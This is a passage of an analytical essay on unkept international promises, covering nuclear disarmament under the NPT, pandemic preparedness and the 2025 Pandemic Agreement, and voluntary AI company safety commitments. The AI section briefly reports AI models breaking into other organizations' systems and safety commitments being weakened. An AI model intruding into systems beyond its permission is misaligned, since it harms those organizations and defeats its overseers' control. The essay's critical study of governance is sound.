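At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* noted that they set no time frame. The conference also agreed on 13 practical steps. In 2010 members adopted a plan of 64 actions, the first 22 of which concerned disarmament. The table tracks some of these promises, along with one about the Middle East from the same 2010 document.

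| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bring the treaty banning all nuclear tests into force (2000 and 2010) | The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons within five years (2000) | Negotiations never started |
| Preserve a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, bring START II into force and conclude START III (2000) | The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, Russia then abandoned START II, and nobody concluded START III |
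| Bring New START into force (2010) | It took effect in 2011, and both sides met its limits by the 2018 deadline |
| Report on disarmament steps by 2014 (2010) | All five states filed reports, but not all gave the size of their arsenals |
| Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (2010) | It never took place, and the 2015 review failed over a plan for a new one |

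The clearest success was New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons until it expired in 2026. The two governments had signed it a month before the 2010 conference, so the plan recorded a decision they had already made.

The production ban was the one new treaty with a target date. It failed because the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that was to negotiate it, works by consensus. The United States and China first disagreed over weapons in space, and later Pakistan blocked the ban itself. Pakistan had not made the promise to negotiate a ban, because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

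The test ban has had more effect than its legal status suggests. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, but none of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states has announced a nuclear test explosion since 1996. The United States does accuse China of conducting a secret one in 2020. Governments can evidently keep a promise that they refuse to make binding, though they can also abandon it more easily than a binding one.

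Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have not agreed on how well they have carried it out. They adopted a plan of action in 2010, but a footnote in the text makes the review of past conduct the conference president's responsibility (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). They therefore did not adopt the review's account of the underlying bargain, which links most countries' decision to renounce nuclear weapons to the nuclear powers' binding commitment to disarm.

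### Fewer warheads, and then more usable ones

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, put the total at 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. By its account, most of the fall happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit more recent agreements.

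Two treaties with inspections accompanied the fall in nuclear arsenals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from each side watching the other. START I, which they signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Russia and the United States met that limit on time in 2001.

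These promises had a much better record than the 13 steps. But governments accept inspectors mainly for cuts they are already willing to make, so the record doesn't prove that inspection caused the cuts. Neither treaty required anyone to dismantle a warhead. In 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the fall, much as the collapse of Soviet industry explains most of Kyoto's surplus. The treaties made it safer to continue by letting each side check what the other was doing.

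The INF Treaty provided for inspections, but it still collapsed in 2019. The inspections had ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile.

The total number of warheads is still falling slightly, but the number that armed forces could use is rising, according to a table by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
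|---|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

A government that dismantles a retired warhead lowers the total without giving up any weapon it planned to use. The rise of 131 warheads is less certain than it looks, because 91 of them come from a higher estimate for Russia, whose stockpile SIPRI describes as relatively stable. The longer trend is more certain, since the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 2025 was the ninth year in a row in which the number of usable warheads increased.

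All nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said the government would stop publishing its size. Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. Kristensen and colleagues think this reduction never happened, and in 2021 the government raised its ceiling to 260.

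### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but according to Breaking Defense (2026), both Putin and the Biden administration promised to respect the limits.

The halt in inspections was an unplanned test of whether the treaty's limits mattered without them. According to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Washington accused Russia of breaking the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, thinks the binding limits held back a Russian build-up. They may have, but Russia might also not have wanted to exceed them, and without inspections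 it was harder to be sure that it hadn't.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, and Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that American officials wanted a wider agreement covering Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks "at this stage" because it thinks the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

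In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks. Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Their 2022 joint statement at least mentioned the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Putin said the new declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

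### What the five states removed in 2026

The review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The immediate cause was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept, particularly after the drafters dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, which caused all three failures. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

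The successive drafts support Chatham House's criticism. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove language that would have committed them to specific action. They did this while Russia was at war in Ukraine and the United States and China were criticizing each other's nuclear policies. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the early and late versions:

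| Kept in some form | Removed or weakened |
|---|---|
| Article VI obligations | The urgency of disarmament |
| The principle that nobody can win a nuclear war | The principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely |
| Dialogue and transparency | A successor to New START |
| Bringing the test ban into force | A halt to producing material for weapons |
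| Reducing the risk of misunderstandings | No first use, and criticism of larger or newer arsenals |

American diplomats also tried to remove the sentence supporting the test ban, the first of the 13 steps from 26 years earlier, but most other countries resisted.

### Three ways to read the record

Nuclear politics scholars Kjølv Egeland, Benoît Pelopidas and Nick Ritchie are among the critics who think that talk of eventual disarmament helps sustain the existing order. If everyone agrees that nuclear weapons will be eliminated one day, the states that have them can present possession as temporary and themselves as responsible caretakers. Ritchie describes a hegemonic order in which powerful states keep the consent of weaker ones partly through modest concessions. Pelopidas stresses that officials and experts find it hard to imagine a future without nuclear weapons.

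Defenders of deterrence hold that nuclear weapons prevent major wars and that deep cuts must wait until the world is safer. American officials made this case in 2026, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argued that stability requires restraint from every side and Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw argued that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds China as well (summarized in Center for Global Security Research, 2026). Defenders also judge the treaty mainly by how far nuclear weapons have spread. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

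Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons think countries without the weapons shouldn't wait for nuclear-armed states to act. The Peace and Health Blog's *advisory opinion of the international court of justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces their effort to Article VI and the 1996 opinion, in which the court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. Supporters wrote such a ban in 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Supporters expect it to stigmatize the weapons, as earlier bans stigmatized landmines and cluster bombs. Opponents call it symbolic because no nuclear-armed state has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never would.

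The timing of the cuts supports the defenders. Warhead numbers fell fastest when relations between Washington and Moscow were best, and arms control broke down as relations worsened. States that were only pretending to disarm would probably not have given up five-sixths of their warheads, although critics can reply that the remaining 12,000 are more than enough to sustain the nuclear order. But bad security conditions don't explain everything. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, when relations with Russia were fairly good.

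Defenders also rarely say which conditions would be good enough for disarmament. In 1982 China did, offering to join in once the superpowers had stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. By the end of the decade it was asking for drastic cuts without giving a number. The United States now wants China included in any new framework, while China wants the United States to go first. China has a reasonable case for this, since it has 620 warheads and the American stockpile is about 3,700. But a government that sincerely intends to disarm later should be able to say roughly what it is waiting for.

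The critics explain the texts better. They expect governments to repeat general promises and resist anything precise enough to be clearly broken, which is what the five nuclear-weapon states did in New York. The evidence from New York also shows who removed the strong clauses, which the evidence from Paris largely did not. It doesn't fully settle why they were removed, because some of the five sincerely believe that a promise of no first use would make war more likely.

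It is less clear that the promises keep the arsenals in place. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the Article VI promise, and they have kept their weapons. A nuclear power evidently doesn't need to promise disarmament to stay armed. Critics could answer that the promises persuade other countries to accept the arrangement. If so, they are becoming less persuasive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states after the conference that it was wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the treaty regardless.

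Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can't credit it alone for the low number of nuclear powers. Almost every country joined, as with the Paris Agreement, so there is no good comparison group. American protection also gave Germany, Japan and South Korea another reason not to build weapons. But the treaty probably helped, and inspectors can check the promise not to acquire weapons much more easily than anyone can check the promise to disarm.

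The prohibition treaty has not reduced any arsenal so far, and most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons. It is fair to call its direct effect "symbolic", but this is an odd complaint from the nuclear powers, since their own refusal to join makes it true. The treaty isn't a shadow solution, because the people who wrote it don't control the weapons and weren't protecting themselves from the sacrifice of giving them up.

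Article VI doesn't fit that label well either. If every country kept the promise in full, most of the danger would be gone, so the nuclear powers' failure to keep it looks more like hypocrisy. The risk-reduction measures that have been replacing it come closer to fitting the label. Governments could carry out every dialogue and hotline agreement in the 2026 draft and still have 12,187 warheads, and the yearly risk of war would still add up over generations.

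### Whether anyone can break a promise without a date

A borrower who promises to repay a loan by Friday has broken his promise if he still hasn't paid on Saturday. If he promises only to repay it some day, there is no particular day on which he breaks the promise. But if he also promised to discuss repayment in good faith, the lender can complain when he refuses every meeting, or attends and rejects every schedule.

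In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, accusing them of breaching a duty to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so the court never considered whether anyone had breached the duty. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

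A court that did consider it would have to judge each government's conduct separately. China is enlarging its arsenal and refusing to negotiate. The United States let New START lapse without answering Russia's offer, although it has proposed wider talks. Russia made that offer, but had already suspended inspections. Each can cite another's behaviour as an excuse, and a country can refuse a bad deal while still acting in good faith.

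The duty to end the arms race is easier to judge because it has a loose time limit, "at an early date". The race slowed and then reversed after 1987. But 56 years after the treaty took effect, China and France are adding warheads and Britain has raised the limit on its own. This is strong evidence of a breach, though no court has found one.

Interim targets would make the rest of Article VI easier to judge too. In 2000, governments set a five-year target for the production ban, and by 2005 it was clear that they had missed it. The 2026 draft contained a smaller improvement, a structured discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' own reports at the next review conference in 2031. When the draft failed, the United States proposed adopting the part on better reviews separately. Russia and China objected, and the conference closed without adopting it.

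## Pandemic preparedness: warnings, scores and the 2025 agreement

The nuclear powers promised disarmament without setting a date, so it is hard to say when they broke that promise. Pandemic preparedness is easier to judge, because experts told governments what to do and by when, and a pandemic began within months. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) listed seven urgent actions and the progress the Board wanted by September 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had convened the Board of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts in 2018.

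### The warning of September 2019

The Board described a "very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and wiping out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. Its model was the 1918 influenza, which infected a third of humanity. COVID-19 was milder. WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) estimated about 18 million. But the Board was right about the kind of disease and that the world wasn't ready for it.

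Much of its advice had been given before. The Board reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. It blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect". Only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. Fifty-nine countries had written national action plans, but none had fully funded its plan. The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build their capacities, but its members never monitored whether they kept this promise.

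Preparedness would have cost only one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. The Board also cited an estimate that spending $1.9–3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would bring benefits of more than $30 billion a year. The World Bank thought a pandemic like that of 1918 would cost $3 trillion, so one every century would cost an average of $30 billion a year, roughly the same as the estimated benefit.

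Given these figures, buck-passing between generations is a poor explanation for the neglect, because people alive in 2019 stood to gain far more than they would have paid. Gardiner's picture of leaders who look no further than the next few elections fits this case well, because any one government will probably leave office before the disaster comes, as with nuclear war. Free riding probably contributed too, since every country benefits from its neighbours' preparations. A recent scare can make leaders look further ahead. South Korea had a serious outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015 and contained a second potential one in 2018.

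Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led an independent review of the response to COVID-19 at the request of WHO's members. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that successful countries had been proactive while unsuccessful ones "denied and delayed". According to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*, the panel thought WHO could have declared an international emergency eight days before it did so on 30 January 2020. Even then, the declaration prompted little preparation, and the panel called February "a lost month" in which many countries seemed to hope that the virus would pass them by. Those governments had been warned, so a lack of information can't explain their delay.

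David Miliband, a member of the panel, pointed out that governments had not acted on earlier committees' recommendations either, as Common Dreams (2021) reported. Their response to the panel's own proposals was also limited. The Independent Panel's *Transforming or tinkering* (2022) found political attention flagging after a year, and Clark and Sirleaf (2024), in *No Time to Gamble*, blamed the partial results on a lack of political leadership and a "fraught and fractious multilateral system". "Lack of leadership" comes close to restating the problem. The O'Neill Institute's *Analysing the COVID-19* complains more specifically that the panel singled out no government for its failures and proposed no means of enforcement. Governments can ignore advice with few consequences if nobody in particular has to answer for it.

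### Scoring countries before the test

In October 2019, a month after the Board's warning, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security group, published the first Global Health Security Index. Their researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, such as whether it had a plan for health emergencies and whether it had tested the plan in an exercise. They grouped the answers into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which includes political stability and the quality of government. They gave each country a score out of 100.

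The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by Britain with 77.9. The makers stressed that no country was fully prepared, but the ranking was easier to remember. On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference to show how ready the United States was. By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 800,000 Americans.

Researchers soon compared the scores with death rates and found that higher-scoring countries tended somewhat to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* looked at deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation with the index was 0.31, on a scale from −1 (higher-scoring countries always had fewer deaths) to +1 (they always had more). WHO's own external evaluations of countries did no better, at 0.37. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly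 developed countries fared worse* reported in 2022 that the index had failed its first real test in most published attempts to check it.

### Correcting the comparison

Some of this failure came from comparing scores with deaths too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain over time. At first, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021. The group is small and the countries are fairly similar, but the study shows how much the result depended on the date.

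Raw death rates also make countries look better than they should if they undercount deaths or have young populations. A country with few laboratories will miss many COVID-19 deaths, and some countries with weak surveillance undercounted them fiftyfold or more. Young populations had lower death rates because the disease was far more dangerous to the old. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They took IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, then divided each country's total by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates.

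| | Older country, score 70 | Younger country, score 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 200 | 150 |
| Deaths expected at American rates for each age | 400 | 60 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 2.5 |

After adjusting for age, the older country did five times better than the younger one. Without that adjustment, its high score looks worthless because it has more deaths per person.

Ledesma and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores and excess deaths (0.11) before correcting for age. After the correction it was −0.39, so higher scores went with fewer deaths, as the index's makers had expected. With national income held constant, each extra 5 points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of 1.79. A 2024 study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows the same shift step by step,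 using deaths in the first 300 days. A score 10 per cent higher went with 3 per cent more reported deaths, but with 7 per cent fewer deaths after allowing for missing data and 10 per cent fewer after also allowing for age. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance.

The rehabilitation is fragile, though, because the relation vanished when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. They note that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, which might hide the benefit of preparedness. But every estimate for a country with poor records depends on a model, and a finding that appears with only one model out of three does not amount to the confirmation they claim. One of the co-authors, Jennifer Nuzzo, had also helped to lead the work on the index. The early claim that preparedness was useless, or even harmful, was wrong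 or at least premature, but how much the measured capacities helped is still uncertain.

### What the scores missed

The risk environment was the category most closely related to fewer deaths (−0.59), and within it, government effectiveness had the closest relation (−0.60). The risk environment was also the only category still related to deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the other two sets of estimates. A government's ability to use laboratories, plans and stockpiles seems to have mattered more than having them.

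The United States, the obvious example, still ranked first in the 2021 edition, but its age-adjusted death ratio was the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries, and it came 30th among them for risk environment. Ledesma and colleagues blame different strategies in different states, early rules that held up testing, and mixed messages to the public. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand did much better. All three are islands, which made it easier to keep the virus out, so geography as well as good government may have contributed to their success.

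According to the GHS Index website, the makers responded by studying whether the 2019 edition contained the right information, and the results pointed to social, political and governance variables. This was a reasonable response, but it came after the pandemic had begun, and the 2019 ranking had put the country with the most impressive equipment first. The Board that issued the 2019 warning also changed its tone, and its 2020 report cited studies in which preparedness scores failed to predict what happened (Stoto et al., 2023).

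The index made complacency easier. Because its scores are based on public documents, a government gets credit for having a plan, and a leader who wants reassurance can cite the score instead of asking whether the plan would work. It would still be wrong to call the index a shadow solution, because it isn't a policy and its makers had no stake in leaving countries unprotected.

### What governments agreed in 2025

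On 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, with none against and 11 abstaining, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The agreement covers far more than vaccines, but most of its duties are qualified (WHO, 2025).

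| Subject | What countries would agree to do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and surveillance | Develop and carry out national plans | Subject to available resources and national law |
| Manufacturing | Spread production more widely across the world | "As appropriate" |
| Technology | Promote its transfer to producers in poorer countries | On terms "as mutually agreed" |
| Publicly funded research | Adopt policies that promote fair access to the products | Each country chooses the terms |
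| National stockpiles | Avoid holding much more than they need in an emergency | "Should" rather than "shall" |
| Money | Maintain or increase domestic funding | "As necessary", subject to available resources |

The most specific promise concerns vaccines, treatments and tests. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its output as it is produced. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need. Manufacturers would sign legally binding contracts, so this part would have more force than anything in the table.

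In exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. The Board had linked the two in 2019, explaining that countries need to trust that they will get the products that result from the samples they share. A government that expects travel bans if it reports an outbreak, and no vaccines if it shares samples, also has a motive for willful ignorance about what is spreading among its people.

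The agreement provides no way to punish a country that breaks its promises. A committee would review progress and make non-binding recommendations in a "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive" manner, the same words used in the Paris Agreement. Countries may go to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing. A party can give notice to withdraw after two years and leave a year later.

The agreement also explicitly gives WHO no authority to change any country's laws or to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. This answered a widespread fear that governments were signing away their sovereignty. The agreement falls well short of what the Independent Panel wanted, because it doesn't give WHO the power to investigate outbreaks without asking the country concerned. Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, 2025), so that older, already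 binding system is now somewhat stronger.

### An annex nobody has finished

Negotiators couldn't agree on how the exchange of pathogens for vaccines would work, so they left it for an annex. Countries can sign the agreement only after WHO's assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's office for the Americas. The annex was due in May 2026, but that month WHO (2026) said that countries needed more time, and the assembly extended the talks to May 2027 or an earlier special session.

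*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a September meeting at which delegates were still discussing basic questions: what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. They reached no consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. The same month, one of the agreement's architects warned about delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).

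After two more weeks of negotiation, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the goal. At the beginning of December 2026, the agreement was not yet open for signature, so no country had signed or ratified it. If a pandemic started now, governments would have only the assembly's request to follow the agreement voluntarily.

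President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and ended American participation in the negotiations. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States was among 59 countries absent from the committee vote, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025). WHO lost one of its largest funders. Its remaining members agreed to raise their fees by 20 per cent, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports, but cut the planned budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

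The American departure can't block the agreement as it nearly blocked Kyoto, because any 60 ratifications will bring it into force. But those 60 might not include the countries that make most of the vaccines. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but in an emergency the US government might stop the doses from leaving. The United States could join later, since the agreement is open to all states, including those outside WHO.

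### Whether the agreement is a shadow solution

The World Socialist Web Site is a partisan outlet, but its description of the agreement as "toothless" is accurate on enforcement. Governments also celebrated early. When WHO's director-general called the agreement and the amended regulations "truly generational accomplishments", the agreement was not binding on any country.

The strongest evidence against the label is the rule that nobody can sign before the annex is finished. It makes the whole agreement depend on the part that will cost rich countries and drug companies most. Leaders who wanted only the appearance of action would have signed the easy articles in 2025, held a ceremony and let work on the annex stall. The rule does have drawbacks. Think Global Health doubts that it gives anyone much leverage, and it delays useful duties, including what Think Global Health describes as the first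 in any international agreement to diversify the manufacture of medical products.

Less powerful countries also shaped some of the weak clauses. GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes research on global health, says that the United States and the EU wanted ambitious surveillance duties, while African countries resisted them as expensive and unfair. Poorer countries asked for money to carry out the new duties and never fully got it. Rich countries' interests therefore help explain the weak prevention articles, but through their reluctance to pay rather than any wish to avoid surveillance. Both sides of this bargain are living people with negotiators to represent them. For naturally occurring diseases, the bargain looks like a hard and unfinished compromise, and the fee increase shows that governments would accept at least a modest cost.

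The label fits better if anyone presents the agreement as the answer to all pandemics, including the engineered ones that worry Ord most. If every country kept every promise in the text, doctors would probably notice a new virus sooner, and poor countries would get vaccines faster. Laboratories would get biosafety and biosecurity training and safer transport, under existing rules. The agreement contains little else that would stop someone from building a pathogen on purpose, and vaccines that arrive months later might not help against one designed to spread quickly and kill most of the people it infects.

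Governments left that danger mainly to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the agreement mentions in its preamble. The convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but has no system for checking whether countries comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits wouldn't catch cheating and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and no government has since won agreement on another verification system. The first objection was serious, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment, but the second put narrower interests ahead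 of inspection. Full compliance with the convention would still remove the danger of biological weapons made by its members, so it isn't a shadow solution. It wouldn't remove the danger of accidents in laboratories doing permitted research, which neither treaty does much to control.

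## Voluntary pledges and weak rules in AI governance

A treaty at least bans biological weapons, but no comparable treaty limits the most powerful AI systems. Most of the rules for these systems began as promises companies made about their own conduct. Like governments under the Paris Agreement, the companies chose their own targets and usually face no penalty for missing them. They can also change their promises without anyone else's approval.

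### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to guard their model weights, the stored numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The other commitments covered rewards for finding flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

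*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without the commitments applying to any of them. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

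The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, each company promised to say which risks it would consider "intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model that posed them. The companies were to publish their plans by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other companies signed later. There was already some reason to doubt such pledges. Four leading developers had agreed at an earlier summit to let government testers examine their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a report that three had not yet done so.

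The Seoul plans follow a pattern that Anthropic set in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On that count, at least four of the companies that signed in Seoul still had no such framework a year after the deadline.

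### Scores and what they miss

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. They gave a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

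A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reason not to reveal to thieves how they protect their model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also blame the commitments' vague wording. A company that secured its weights but disclosed nothing would get none of the three points for security, while one that published strict rules and ignored them might get all three. The Global Health Security Index had the same weakness when it gave countries credit for having a plan.

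The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) relies more on judgment. For the previous edition, a panel of AI academics and governance experts graded eight companies on public material and on a survey that five of the companies answered (Fortune, 2025). The summer edition covered nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic led with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, so its standards are probably stricter than the companies would choose, but it applies the same standards to all of them.

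Neither method reveals much of what happens inside a company. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments and ranked first for risk assessment in the summer index. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. Anthropic ranked first in the index overall. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later read an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress had sped up.

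Scores also can't show what a company would have done anyway. A developer has commercial reasons to test its products and protect them from theft, regardless of what it promised the White House. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish, six months after making a promise, a list of what they did to keep it, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

### The promises change

A developer gives up nothing by committing to a threshold that is far in the future. As their models improved, the three leading developers revised their frameworks several times, and each made some safeguards depend on what its rivals did.

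| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | One company's safeguards do little for society if others have none |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have changed the level of risk |
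| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its next security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main route to the harms in question |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The promise to pause disappears, and some stronger safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | A company that paused alone would let less careful developers set the pace |

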